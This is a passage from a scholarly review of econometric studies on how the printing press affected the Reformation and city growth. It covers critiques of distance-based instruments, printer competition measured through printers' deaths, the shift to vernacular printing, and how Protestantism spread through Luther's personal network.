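The idea of using distance from Mainz came from research on Protestantism. In 2009 the economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann used distance from Wittenberg as an instrument for whether Prussian counties became Protestant. They reasoned that Luther's ideas spread outward in circles because news travelled slowly. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, tested that premise against records of what printers published and when.

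By the end of 1517, within about two months of the theses, printers had published Luther's first writings against indulgences in Wittenberg, Leipzig, Nuremberg, Landshut and Basel, which is at the far edge of the Empire. By January 1518 the theses had reached Rome, where papal theologians examined them. Between 1517 and 1530, 63 European cities printed something by or about Luther, and a city's distance from Wittenberg does not predict the year it first did so.

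Pamphlets allow a more exact test, because the same title can be tracked across cities. Zhao used the historian Hans-Joachim Köhler's sample, which contains 904 editions of Luther's pamphlets from 31 cities. Almost half came from presses more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg, and 186 titles appeared in more than one city. Most of these titles appeared both within and beyond 400 kilometres of Wittenberg, usually in the same year, and the more distant printers were about a month behind on average. When Zhao compared the publication dates of the same title in different cities, an extra 100 kilometres added about a week, a delay that is not statistically different from zero.

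The records give only the year of publication, so they cannot reliably show delays of a few weeks. Some printers in other towns put Wittenberg on their title pages, which makes Wittenberg look more important than it was. The year of a first printing is also only the latest date by which a text had arrived. This strengthens the conclusion, because travellers carried copies and spread news by word of mouth, so the ideas may have arrived sooner. By the time the first territories became officially Protestant, around 1525, people throughout the Empire had been able to read or hear Luther's arguments for years.

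The results for the quantity of printing are similar. Excluding Wittenberg's own output, Zhao finds that cities farther from Wittenberg printed more editions of each title. Being close to Wittenberg may have improved access in the town's immediate surroundings, but not across the Empire.

This evidence also bears on Rubin's mechanism. If a new pamphlet was available almost everywhere within months, a local press could have made only a modest difference to when people in a town heard the news. A local press may have mattered more for the price and volume of pamphlets and for the number of local people with a stake in the trade. But pamphlets spread so fast because printers already working in dozens of cities were ready to reprint whatever sold. Printing could therefore have been essential to the Reformation as a whole while making little difference between one town and the next, and comparing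 towns would then miss most of its effect.

### Distances from the wrong places

Distance from Wittenberg is a good predictor of which cities became Protestant, even if Luther's ideas did not spread from there in circles. Zhao attributes this to spatial autocorrelation. Protestant and Catholic cities each formed large blocks on the map, and distance from any fixed point also changes smoothly across a map. Two smooth patterns will usually show some correlation, even if neither affects the other.

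Zhao took the economist Davide Cantoni's data on sixteenth-century German cities and replaced distance from Wittenberg with distance from 25 other places. Distance from 24 of them was a statistically significant predictor of Protestantism, 21 at the 1 percent level. These places included Trier, which Zhao chose because Karl Marx was born there, an arbitrary point in the Black Forest, Vienna, seat of the Catholic Habsburgs, and Rome. In the regressions, German cities closer to Rome were more likely to become Protestant. When Zhao put all the coefficients on a common scale, Rome had the second-strongest effect and Wittenberg ranked 23rd out of 26.

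The other variables partly explain the oddity. Cantoni's regression adjusts for latitude and longitude, which together determine a city's distance from any point, so the city's distance from Rome can't change while both are held constant. The regression can still produce a coefficient because it adjusts for latitude and longitude linearly, and distance is not a linear function of them. But the coefficient then reflects the slight curvature that remains, which makes it hard to interpret. Zhao found similar results after dropping longitude. Dittmar's regressions include latitude, longitude and their product, so they have the same problem.

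Zhao also ran simulations representing Germany as a square, with two points placed at random in each, a true centre and a false one. The chance that a town adopts the new religion depends only on its distance from the true centre. A researcher who observes 1,000 towns and measures their distance from the false centre still finds a statistically significant effect 94 percent of the time. With 50 true centres, the false centre was significant at the 1 percent level in 60 percent of trials. Replacing the true centre with a dividing line, such as a river with converts on one side, produced false positives about as often as a single true centre did.

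The 94 percent figure probably overstates the risk in real studies. In the simulation, the researcher observes each town's exact chance of adoption, without random variation, and makes no adjustment for latitude or longitude. With so little noise, even a weak accidental correlation will look significant. Real data on a few hundred cities are much noisier. The replications with Cantoni's data go wrong 24 times out of 25, and they are more persuasive than the simulation because they use actual cities and the original adjustments.

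The choice of centre can also reverse a study's conclusion. With distance from Wittenberg as the instrument, Becker and Woessmann's data imply that an entirely Protestant county would have a literacy rate 19 percentage points higher than an entirely Catholic one. With distance from Rome, the rate would be 12 points lower. Both instruments pass the usual test of strength, so the choice between them has to rest on historical knowledge of how Protestantism spread, and the printing records do not support choosing Wittenberg.

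Zhao's argument extends the economist Morgan Kelly's 2019 warning that spatial autocorrelation makes many studies of the distant past look more certain than they are. One check is to test whether a regression's errors are similar in neighbouring cities. Kelly treats a score above 2 as a sign of trouble. When Boerner and colleagues ran this test on their own regressions, those for the adoption of clocks and presses passed, with scores of 1.6 and 1.2. For the Reformation, the score was 1.6 in 1530, but 3.7 in 1560 and 2.4 in 1600. They caution that scores from this kind of model are not directly comparable with the usual ones. Even so, the 1560 and 1600 results warrant more caution than their published standard errors suggest.

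### How far the criticism applies to Mainz

Zhao discusses Mainz in one paragraph of the main text, and all of the paper's replications with alternative places concern Wittenberg. In that paragraph, Zhao argues that distance from Mainz should not have mattered as late as 1500, because presses were operating in more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries by 1480 and the technology was therefore available nearly everywhere.

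That argument is weaker than the one about Wittenberg. Any printer could copy a pamphlet in a few days, but a town that wanted its own press needed someone with years of training, and such people were still scarce in 1480. Distance could therefore have mattered in the early decades, and the data would still reflect that because they record whether a city had a press by 1500. But 120 cities are more than half of the 205 that had a press by 1500, and the later adopters could recruit a printer from a nearby town. For them, the distance to the nearest working press should have mattered more than the distance to Mainz.

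Dittmar had anticipated part of the objection by including distance from Mainz and distance from Wittenberg in the same regression. Distance from Mainz still predicts the adoption of presses as strongly as before, and distance from Wittenberg is not a significant predictor. In Zhao's simulations, such a regression always favours the true centre over a false one, provided that only one centre mattered. The results for city growth are less clear. Both distances have a coefficient of −0.03, but only the one for Mainz, which is estimated more precisely, is significant.

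Dittmar also repeated the full calculation with five other cities in place of Mainz, and none gave a statistically significant effect of printing on growth. The table shows each estimate with its approximate standard error, calculated from the test statistic Dittmar reports.

| Distance from | Estimated effect of a press (log points) | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 0.58 | 0.29 |
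| Venice | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| London | 1.20 | 3.5 |
| Wittenberg | 2.21 | 3.5 |
| Amsterdam | −3.00 | 3.2 |
| Paris | −14.25 | 120 |

A good placebo result would be a precise estimate close to zero, and four of these do not meet that standard. An effect of −14.25 log points would mean that a press made a city more than a million times smaller. Such estimates arise when an instrument barely predicts adoption, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. This suggests that distance from Paris, London, Amsterdam or Wittenberg did not predict presses well, whereas nearly every distance predicted Protestantism in Zhao's replications. But it provides almost no evidence on whether distance from Mainz is a valid instrument for estimating printing's effect on growth.

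Distance from Venice is different because its estimate has a standard error only half that for Mainz. An instrument usually yields such a precise estimate only if it predicts adoption well, so distance from Venice probably predicted presses at least as strongly as distance from Mainz. The estimated effect of printing using Venice is close to zero, although the two estimates are too imprecise to show a difference. Nobody thinks that printers carried a secret out of Venice, so if distance from it does predict presses, the likely reason is that northern Italy had many cities with presses.

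The link between distance from Mainz and having a press is less certain than it looks from the standard errors. Dittmar's standard errors allow for shared influences on cities in the same country, but this correction is unreliable with few countries, and the data cover no more than 15. Boerner and colleagues faced the same problem. In their test of the instruments, the coefficient of distance on having a press was −0.09 with a standard error of 0.03, which looks clearly significant. When they used a resampling method suited to small numbers of countries, the p-value was 0.234, well short of significance. In a separate sample of 126 cities in the German lands, the coefficient had the wrong sign and was far from significant, so they did not use distance to study the Reformation in that sample. Dittmar had found the expected sign with 85 German-speaking cities and different adjustments.

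The estimated link between distance and having a press also varies in size. A city twice as far from Mainz as another was 4 percentage points less likely to have a press in Dittmar's data, about 7 points in the main model of Boerner and colleagues, and 12 to 13 points in Rubin's. The samples and adjustments differ, so the figures need not agree. But each study's final estimates are calculated by dividing by this first-stage figure, so a threefold range is a reason to distrust their exact size.

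A simple, direct test would be to rerun Dittmar's and Rubin's regressions with many other cities in place of Mainz, as Zhao did for Wittenberg, and report how well distance from each city predicts presses, growth and Protestantism. If Mainz stood out for presses, the historical account would be much better supported. Zhao knew of no earlier re-examination of the Mainz instrument, and neither Dittmar nor Rubin appears to have published a reply. For now, the history makes it plausible that being near Mainz helped a town get a press, but the statistics do not show that being near Mainz affected growth or religion only through printing.

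### What drew printers to a town

Boerner and colleagues directly studied why some cities got presses and others did not, focusing on skills. Printing and clockmaking both required precise metalwork. About 60 percent of medieval and Renaissance clockmakers came from the smiths' trades, and Gutenberg was a goldsmith. The researchers estimate that a city that had built a public mechanical clock by 1450 was 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500.

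Clocks also went to prosperous places, so the paper uses an instrument based on solar eclipses. Some parts of Europe saw at least two within a century between 800 and 1283. The argument is that repeated eclipses encouraged interest in the sky, which led people to build astronomical instruments, the forerunners of mechanical clocks. This causal chain is long, and eclipse paths are smooth bands across the map, so Zhao's criticism could also apply here. In detailed data for the Holy Roman Empire, the eclipse instrument is weak, and the estimated effect of a clock is between 162 and 238 percentage points, even though a probability cannot rise by more than 100. The paper acknowledges that these figures are too high and attributes them to the weak instrument.

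By contrast, Dittmar's evidence on skills shows that German-speaking cities near metalworking districts or iron mills were no more likely to get a press. Both findings can be right, because a region that smelted iron did not necessarily have goldsmiths and locksmiths in its towns.

Two newer studies emphasise religious demand. Using data from the Holy Roman Empire, Wegmueller and Sussman (2025), in *Tradition Meets Innovation*, estimate that a city without a press was more than twice as likely to get one in a given period if it had many monasteries rather than few. Doucette (2025), in *The Dominican Order and the Printing Press*, found that cities that had a Dominican monastery before the press was invented were more than twice as likely to adopt it. Doucette argues that print suited the missionary work of the Dominicans, an order of preachers. Neither result proves that monks brought in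 the printers, since religious orders may have settled in the same busy towns that printers later preferred.

If monasteries attracted presses, the findings support Rubin's account of why the plain estimates are low. Printers would have gone disproportionately to towns where the old Church was well established, and its strength there would have offset some or all of a press's effect on the Reformation. Researchers could check this without relying on Mainz by adding the new data on each city's monasteries to Rubin's plain regression. They could then see whether the estimated effect of a press rises from between 0 and 11 points towards the 29 to 52 points estimated with the instrument.

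## Printers' deaths, local competition and what was printed

Dittmar's growth estimates and Rubin's Reformation estimates are based only on whether a city had a press by 1500. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) examine what each city's printers published and how many rivals they had. They argue that competition among local printers changed what was printed, and that this changed the city. They test this on Protestant writings, which they link to new city laws, and on business textbooks, which they link to city growth. In June 2026 the research index EconPapers still listed the study only as a discussion paper.

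### Identifying firms and classifying books

Dittmar and Seabold took data on some 295,000 publications that appeared in Europe between 1454 and 1600 from the Universal Short Title Catalogue. They identified firms from the inscriptions that name a work's printer and checked the results against a biographical dictionary of German-speaking printers. Inscriptions can be wrong, as on the pamphlets that named Wittenberg but were printed elsewhere.

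The catalogue marks works as religious but does not record whether they were Protestant or Catholic, and historians do not know the beliefs of many authors. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used the wording of titles, which were often longer than 140 characters and summarised the argument. They measured which phrases known Protestants and known Catholics each used more often, then classified every other author in German-speaking Europe by which side's language their titles resembled more. Titles that began "a sermon on the" were typical of Protestants, while "sacrament of the altar" and references to Our Lady were typical of Catholics. Using an earlier version of the measure, Dittmar and Seabold (2015), in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, showed that the language of religious works shifted abruptly towards the Protestant side after 1517, in Latin as well as in German.

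Any method of classifying authors as Protestant or Catholic will misclassify some of them. Random errors make differences between cities look smaller than they were. If a share *e* of the works on each side is misclassified, the measured difference between two cities is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With one work in ten misclassified, a true gap of 50 percentage points in the Protestant share would appear as 40. Errors related to the type of book are more troublesome, because a Catholic who mostly wrote sermons could be classified as a Protestant.

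### Local monopolies and cartels

Close to 40 percent of cities with printing had only one firm, according to Dittmar and Seabold. This share and the count of publications come from an early draft, and later versions may differ slightly. Newcomers faced few legal obstacles, but the cost of type and paper limited their number. Firms that shared a city often agreed, formally or informally, not to compete, but these agreements tended to break down, and periods of fierce competition followed.

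Local rivalry could matter only if printers elsewhere were too far away to compete fully. To measure the cost of distance, Dittmar and Seabold used the purchase records of Christopher Columbus's son, who bought books in dozens of cities. Prices also suggest that local rivals mattered. In an article on an LSE blog, Dittmar and Seabold report that book prices in a city fell by 25 percent when one more firm entered the market, and by more when the newcomer ended a monopoly. Prices in general were falling by 2.4 percent a year, or 1.7 percent after adjustment for books' content and physical features. One more firm thus lowered local prices as much as 12 to 17 years of the general decline did. The article does not give a margin of error.

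In *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550*, Zhao (2025) argues that printers specialised in different works and traded them widely, which gave readers more variety. Printers had to pay for typesetting before they sold any copies, so two shops had little reason to print the same book. If that is right, a town's only printer still had to compete with books printed elsewhere, and the number of firms in a city is a poor measure of competition.

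The two accounts may describe different kinds of printed work. A printer could sell a few copies of a long scholarly work in each of many cities, so he had good reason to look for buyers far away. Short pamphlets needed little typesetting, so printers in many cities reprinted them, as Zhao's earlier research showed. The number of local firms is therefore probably a better measure of competition for Reformation pamphlets than for books in general. Both accounts also imply that printers tried to avoid selling the same thing as their neighbours, and after 1517 religion was an obvious way to differ.

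### What a printer's death changed

Cities with many printers were usually larger and richer than cities with few, and printers may have moved to places where they expected demand for new ideas. Comparing the two groups therefore raises the same problem as comparing cities with and without a press. To get around it, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers, which changed local competition for reasons unrelated to a city's prospects.

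In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities from year to year. When an owner died prematurely, the firm's output fell sharply, but new firms then entered the city, and competition increased and remained higher. Some of these firms were newly founded, and others moved in from other cities. A master printer needed languages, mechanical skill and business contacts, and heirs could rarely supply all three. The death also removed a party to any agreement that had limited local competition.

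Deaths thus serve as an instrument for competition, as distance from Mainz did for having a press. They can identify the effect of competition only if their timing is unrelated to anything else that affected a city's later printing. An epidemic would violate this condition if it killed printers and also made survivors more receptive to a new religion. Large printing centres are another problem, since more printers will die in a city with ten than in a city with one. Dittmar and Seabold adjust for how much each city printed before the Reformation and what kinds of works it printed, which should remove much of the difference between large and small centres. When they study overall output, they compare years within the same city and decade, which removes lasting differences between cities.

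Dittmar and Seabold also use the deaths of printers who had already retired as a placebo test. An epidemic would kill retired printers too, but their deaths should not open the market to newcomers. If these deaths also predicted more Protestant printing, something other than competition would have to explain the result. The test requires a complete list of deaths, which exists only for German-speaking cities. Elsewhere, the evidence comes from title pages that name a printer's widow or heirs. These leave out deaths that closed a shop, which could exaggerate the increase in competition. They could compare the two kinds of evidence for business textbooks, and the results were similar, though somewhat stronger with the complete list.

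The estimate also assumes that the deaths affected what a city printed only through the number of competitors, and the deaths of retired printers cannot test this. When an active printer died, someone new took over the shop or its customers, and that person was probably younger and less attached to old clients. If these newcomers were also more open to Luther, Protestant printing would have increased even without more competition.

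Some printers moved between cities. If one left Ulm for Augsburg, Augsburg gained a competitor and Ulm lost one, but the region had no more printers than before. The estimated effect per firm can still be right, because the method compares the difference in output with the difference in the number of firms. Researchers can therefore use deaths to estimate how competition affected one city relative to another, even if the deaths didn't increase competition overall.

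Dittmar and Seabold also use long-standing differences in the number of printing firms, which exclude printers who arrived just before 1517 because they sensed a change in the public mood. However, a city that had many printers for decades may always have been more open to new ideas. Printers' deaths help address this problem because they change competition suddenly, whether or not a city is open to new ideas. Both approaches support the same conclusion, which makes it more convincing than either would alone.

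### Competition and Protestant printing

Dittmar and Seabold studied over 190 German-speaking cities and towns, of which 55 had printing before 1517. The median city with printing had two active firms on the eve of the Reformation. One additional firm was associated with about 20 percent more Protestant content afterwards, adjusting for the size and composition of earlier output. They published this figure without a standard error in a column for general readers. They report that the two approaches to causation support this association, but do not give separate estimates for them.

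The increase in Protestant content averaged 20 percent per firm, but it was uneven. It was clearest between cities with no printing or one firm and cities with two or three. This suggests that competition between printers mattered more than the presence of a press.

Dittmar and Seabold count printing firms just before the Reformation because the Reformation soon affected the trade. Some cities restricted religious printing in response, and popular pamphlets could attract new printers. The number of firms in 1525 would therefore partly result from what Dittmar and Seabold wanted to explain.

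More firms could simply mean more printing of every kind. Adjusting for earlier output reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because a city with several workshops could expand faster when demand surged. Dittmar and Seabold found that competition before 1517 predicted religious printing in general, and Protestant printing most strongly. This is consistent with rivalry pushing some printers towards the new ideas, but most of the new demand was also for Protestant works.

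A second firm may have mattered so much because it was less dependent on the city council. Councils were initially hostile to the reformers, and they were valuable customers for official notices and forms. A city's only printer was usually also its official printer, and if it published Luther, it risked losing this work or having the council invite a competitor. Where there were several firms, typically only one had the council's business, so the others had less to lose. Known city printers were not among the early supporters of the Reformation.

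Many printers cared more about sales than doctrine. In Basel, where the trade had concentrated on Latin works for scholars, Adam Petri took over the local market for Lutheran writings. All five major firms in Strasbourg, including that of Johann Grüninger, a committed Catholic, printed Protestant works. Johann Schott's printing of Luther's *Babylonian Captivity* sold well in 1520, and a few weeks later he printed the pope's condemnation of Luther. These examples make the commercial explanation credible, but Strasbourg was a large printing centre in a free city, and its printers may also have shared their customers' sympathies.

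### From pamphlets to city laws

A city council that adopted the Reformation usually passed an ordinance reorganising worship, poor relief and schools. Dittmar and Seabold collected these laws, most of which date from before the middle of the sixteenth century. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg settled each territory's religion and largely stopped further change. The laws measure the outcome more exactly than Rubin's record of whether a city was Protestant, because each has a date and required a political decision.

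Cities with more Protestant printing in the first years of the Reformation were more likely to pass such a law. Dittmar and Seabold report that the link also holds when they use only the differences in Protestant printing that followed printers' deaths before 1517. Their summaries for general readers support the direction of the effect but don't show its size. They leave out how many percentage points a given increase in Protestant printing added to the chance of a law, and how precise that estimate is.

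Before 1517, the cities that later passed laws printed much the same kind of religious works as the cities that did not, with no clear difference in trend. This makes obvious earlier differences less likely, but it doesn't rule out a difference in how ready people were to welcome Luther's arguments. Nobody had published those arguments yet, so even a city full of receptive people would have had few Protestant-sounding books to buy.

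The deaths are also weaker evidence about laws than about printing. An additional firm brought more Protestant works, but it also lowered the price of every book by a quarter and widened the range of other titles. Any of these changes could have helped citizens organise against a council. The deaths can therefore support the claim that competition led to new laws, but attributing those laws to Protestant content in particular requires assuming that cheaper and more varied books on other subjects had no effect.

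Dittmar and Seabold report that the link between competition and legal change was strong in cities ruled by feudal lords and relatively weak in free cities. They conclude that media competition mattered most where people had the least political freedom. Citizens of a lord's city had few official ways to demand reform, and each had an incentive to let others take the risk of protesting. Pamphlets could show them that others wanted reform too.

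A simpler explanation is that free cities had less room for an effect, since most of them adopted the Reformation and many would probably have done so whatever their printers did. There were also few free cities, so the estimate for them is imprecise. Its margin of error may be wide enough to include the stronger estimate for lords' towns, so the two results alone do not establish that the groups differ. The finding for lords' towns is still valuable because it shows that the association does not come only from self-governing cities with many printers and a tradition of independence.

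### Merchants' manuals and growth

To study city growth, Dittmar and Seabold sorted publications by subject. They identified merchants' manuals by matching the catalogue with a specialist bibliography. These manuals explained, among other things, bills of exchange (written orders that let merchants settle debts without moving coins). Cities that printed more of these manuals grew faster between 1500 and 1600. No other kind of printing had a robust link with growth.

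That result helps to explain why Dittmar had earlier found so little connection between growth and the total number of editions per inhabitant. Manuals made up well under one percent of all publications. If they were the books that mattered for trade, they would barely affect a count dominated by sermons, legal texts and schoolbooks.

Commercial cities bought more commercial books, so Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths here as well. They found that the deaths of printers who specialised in manuals predicted the later output of manuals and city growth, while the deaths of other printers had little effect on manuals and none on growth. This is a stronger check than the one for city laws, because if deaths affected growth through epidemics or through cheaper books in general, the deaths of other printers should have affected it too. But few printers specialised in manuals, so a few cities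 could strongly influence the result. The published summaries describe the growth effect as positive but do not give its size or standard error.

Some evidence from merchants' records fits the finding. Arabic numerals had been known in Europe since the 1200s, but merchants still kept their accounts in Roman numerals. An Antwerp manual of 1561 showed examples in both, and the books of the Antwerp cloth merchant Frans de Pape changed from Roman to Arabic numerals in the same decade. Buyers also paid well for this knowledge. In the accounts of the Antwerp printer Christopher Plantin for 1564–65, only a richly illustrated anatomy book cost more than Pierre Savonne's accounting manual. But historians have long disputed how much the new methods helped, because many firms were slow to adopt double-entry bookkeeping and prospered without it.

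Biographies come closer to showing effects on individual readers. Dittmar and Seabold took notable people from a standard dictionary of German biography and grouped them by city and date of birth. When a manual printer's death changed the local supply of manuals, it also changed how many people then in their late teens or early adulthood later achieved distinction in business and other middle-class careers, but not how many did so in the Church or the nobility. A general boom does not easily explain this difference, since it would presumably have helped ambitious people in every career.

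### From Latin to spoken languages

Language also limited who could use a book, since most people did not read Latin. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2021), in *Language, Knowledge, and Growth*, traced the change to vernaculars, the languages people spoke, in more than 350,000 titles from the same catalogue. The vernacular share rose from around 30 percent in 1500 to almost 60 percent in 1600, while total output grew from fewer than 2,000 titles a year to nearly 6,000. These figures imply that vernacular titles increased about sixfold, from some 600 to 3,600 a year, and that Latin titles also increased, from about 1,400 to 2,400. Vernacular books therefore mostly added to Latin printing rather than replacing it.

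The shift to vernacular printing accelerated after 1517. Binzel and colleagues compared the growth of vernacular and Latin printing within each city, which removes any influence that affected both languages equally. Vernacular output pulled ahead first in the Holy Roman Empire and about a decade later elsewhere. Printers had learned from Luther's German writings that ordinary people would pay for books they could understand, and translations of the Bible helped to standardise the written forms of spoken languages. The Reformation thus changed the book trade as well as being spread by it, so a simple correlation between Protestantism and printing after 1517 will include influence in both directions.

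This comparison can exaggerate the growth of vernacular printing. If a printer publishes a work in German that would otherwise have appeared in Latin, vernacular output rises by one and Latin output falls by one, so the gap widens by two. The continued growth of Latin printing suggests such substitution was not the main reason the gap widened, but it may have been substantial in some cities.

Vernacular printing also became more varied, with works by more authors, including more from modest backgrounds, and on subjects that had hardly appeared in print before, such as farming, architecture, economics and the news. Binzel and colleagues found similar changes, though somewhat later, when they excluded from the analysis every Protestant city and every Catholic city within 100 kilometres of one. New laws and schools in Protestant towns therefore do not fully explain the wider choice of books.

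To study how vernacular printing affected city growth, Binzel and colleagues used the distance between a city's spoken language and Latin as an instrument. Printers in places whose language resembled Latin could more easily borrow words and grammar for a written standard. Outside the Empire, vernacular printing grew faster in such cities after 1517 but not before. They estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in vernacular titles between 1518 and 1600, the difference between Bamberg (100 titles) and Valencia (905), raised city growth in the seventeenth century by 17 percent. They introduce this figure with the words "if taken at face value".

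Their examples involve roughly a ninefold increase in titles. If the 17 percent refers to population size at the end of the century, doubling the number of vernacular titles would add about 5 percent, and multiplying it by 2.7 would add about 7 log points. Queiró estimated 8.4 log points for a similar proportional increase in all books per head. The agreement is encouraging, but the studies use different measures of printing and cover different periods.

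The language instrument has weaknesses similar to those of distance from Mainz. People who spoke a language close to Latin may also have found it easier to learn Latin or to trade with Italy, and either could have affected growth. Comparing cities within the same country reduces this problem. But languages cover large, continuous areas, so Zhao's warning about spatial autocorrelation applies too.

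Cities with more vernacular titles were also the birthplaces of more famous people in the seventeenth century. Binzel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that broader access to knowledge produced more highly skilled people. Some of the association may reflect record-keeping, since people born in a city with a busy press had more ways to become famous.

These results are hard to reconcile fully with Dittmar and Seabold's finding that only business books had a robust link with growth. Vernacular titles included many practical works, which could explain part of the overlap. The studies also cover different periods, with Dittmar and Seabold examining growth up to 1600 and Binzel and colleagues the century after. A regression that included both merchants' manuals and other vernacular books could show whether language mattered apart from commercial content.

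### What a yes-or-no record of a press leaves out

A study that records a press as present or absent estimates an average over very different local markets. Suppose a press had no effect on the Reformation where one firm had a monopoly and raised the chance of a city turning Protestant by 17 percentage points where two or more firms competed. With monopolies in 40 percent of press cities, the study would find an effect of about 10 points:

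0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 17 ≈ 10

The figure of 10 would be the correct average across press cities, but no actual city would have had an effect of that size. In a region where 80 percent of press cities had a monopoly, the estimate from the same study would be only 3 points, even with identical technology. This limits how far an estimate from one setting can apply to another, even before comparing printing with newer technologies.

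The measure is also imprecise about timing. A press that opened in 1475 and closed five years later counts the same as one with thirty years of continuous work by 1517, and a city that got its first press in 1505 counts as having none. In a plain regression, Rubin found no effect on Protestantism by 1530. Grouping competitive, monopolised and closed presses together may partly explain this, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because such averaging usually shrinks an effect without removing it.

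Competition is another reason to doubt the Mainz instrument. If cities near Mainz had more printers, and competition among those printers helped the Reformation, Rubin's estimates overstate the effect of printing in a town with a single printer. This would be true even if distance from Mainz affected the Reformation only through printing.

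## Personal networks, trade routes and the spread of the Reformation

The studies described so far treat each city as a separate case whose outcome depended on its own printers, customers and location. But city councils watched one another. A council that replaced the old church risked losing trade and provoking the emperor to retaliate, and it had less to fear if its trading partners had already done the same. Sociologists have therefore studied how the Reformation spread from city to city through personal contacts and trade.

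### How diffusion studies work

A diffusion study asks when each place adopts an idea or practice, given who its neighbours and contacts are. In each period, such as a year, every city that has not yet adopted has some chance of doing so. In its simplest form, the model is

chance of adopting = a + b × traits + c × neighbours that have adopted + d × contacts with the movement

Traits are features of a city, such as its size or self-government. Neighbours can be the nearest cities on the map or the next ones along a trade route. Contacts are personal links, such as a resident who corresponds with a leader of the movement. If c is above zero, each adoption makes the surrounding cities more likely to adopt in the next period, so a small early difference can grow. Everton and Pfaff (2022), in *Historical and Comparative Research on Social Diffusion*, observe that researchers do not always specify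 a diffusion model.

A council might not take a risky step until several others had done so. Sociologists call this a complex contagion, unlike a disease, which can spread through a single contact. *The Diffusion of Protestantism in Northern Europe* (Wurpts, Corcoran and Pfaff, 2018) stresses that the number of separate sources matters, so hearing from one convert ten times is not the same as hearing from ten converts. In theory, complex contagions spread best in clustered networks, where a city's neighbours are also linked to each other, but clustering also keeps an idea from travelling far. In the simulations in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2025), complex contagions spread better in clustered networks under some conditions and in random networks under others.

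The full model requires a date for each adoption. *Adopting a New Religion* (Cantoni 2012) uses such dates for the territories of the Empire to study how Protestantism spread. Most of the city studies below have data only on whether a city was Protestant by a certain year, so they estimate a single probability of adoption for the whole period.

Even with exact dates for each town's conversion, it is hard to tell whether towns influenced one another or converted separately because they were alike. Suppose three weaving towns, A, B and C, trade with one another, and three grain-growing towns trade among themselves. A turns Protestant in 1523, B in 1524 and C in 1525, while the grain towns stay Catholic. B may have copied A, and C may have copied both. But weavers everywhere may have resented the clergy's tax exemptions, and each council may have given in when its own dispute became severe.

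Both explanations fit the dates equally well. They differ only in whether B and C would still have converted if the roads between the weaving towns had been closed. If B and C were copying, they would have stayed Catholic. Adjusting for weaving does not help, because the weaving towns traded only with each other. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need a weaving town with no link to A, or a grain town that traded with A.

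### Luther's letters, visits and students

Becker, Hsiao and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations*, recorded Luther's links to 300 cities in the Empire up to the end of 1522, just before the first cities formally adopted the Reformation. They counted 152 letters that he sent to people outside Wittenberg and Erfurt, where he had lived. Their main analysis leaves out the 82 letters he received, since these could have come from admirers or enemies he had not influenced. They used a register of his known activities to find his visits, and the University of Wittenberg's lists to find the home towns of students who enrolled between 1517 and 1522.

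By 1530, 19 percent of the 300 cities were Protestant. The table compares cities with and without each link. The last two columns give the estimated difference in percentage points after adjustment, with standard errors in brackets.

| Link to Luther by 1522 | Share of cities with the link | Protestant by 1530, with / without the link | Adjusted for city traits | Also adjusted for position on trade routes |
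|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 9% | 46% / 17% | 14 (6) | 12 (7) |
| Visited by Luther | 11% | 50% / 16% | 19 (7) | 15 (7) |
| Sent a student | 41% | 38% / 7% | 10 (4) | 14 (5) |
| Any of these | 45% | 36% / 6% | 12 (5) | 14 (5) |

The adjustments cover much the same traits as Rubin's, including presses, universities, bishops and distance from Wittenberg. They remove between 45 and 69 percent of the raw gaps, so much of the contrast comes from the kinds of cities Luther was linked to. The remaining gaps are still substantial and grow with the amount of contact. Each additional visit is associated with a 9 percentage point higher chance of being Protestant, and each letter with a 2.7 point higher chance. But only 29 of the cities received a letter, so the 46 percent represents about 13 places.

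The last column uses only the 263 cities that appear on maps of trade routes. The link with letters is no longer statistically significant, mainly because the sample is smaller. A city's own position on the trade routes, such as how many routes it lay on, has no significant link with adoption.

Becker and colleagues illustrate their argument with Konstanz and Überlingen, two self-governing towns on opposite shores of Lake Constance, about 400 miles from Wittenberg. The towns were similar in size, and neither had a press in 1500. Konstanz had a bishop, which should have made reform harder. But people in Konstanz had exchanged letters with Luther, and five students from the town went to Wittenberg after 1517, while Überlingen had no links to him. One of the students, Thomas Blarer, came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the council in 1525. Konstanz adopted the Reformation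 in 1527, and Überlingen stayed Catholic.

Überlingen had publicly burned Luther's works in 1521, two years before Blarer returned to Konstanz, so the two towns may already have differed in their attitude to reform. A town that burned Luther's books was also unlikely to send him students. The burning also shows that his writings had reached a town with no press and no personal link to him.

### Did Luther choose receptive cities?

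Luther had good reason to write to towns where he expected a hearing, and that choice alone could make his letters look effective. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 towns are receptive to reform and 60 are not. Half of the receptive towns will turn Protestant whatever Luther does, as will 5 percent of the others. He writes to 20 of the receptive towns and 5 of the others. Of the towns that get a letter, 41 percent turn Protestant, against 17 percent of the rest. The letters in this example have no effect, yet the contrast is close to the real one of 46 percent against 17.

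Some of the evidence counts against such an extreme account. Luther also wrote often to people in Leipzig and Mainz, which were centres of opposition. All the recorded links date from before the first formal adoptions, so he cannot have been writing to towns because they were already officially Protestant. But a town could have been sympathetic for years before its council acted.

His visits have the largest estimated effect of the three links, and they are more convincing evidence because he chose few of his destinations. He travelled on the business of his monastic order, to academic debates in Heidelberg and Leipzig, and to Augsburg and Worms to answer to papal officials and the Imperial Diet, the assembly of the Empire. After the emperor outlawed him in 1521, he could hardly travel at all. But the towns that hosted debates and assemblies were not typical, and he could choose where to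 stop and preach along the way. A stronger test would compare the towns on his road to Worms with similar towns on roads he could have taken instead.

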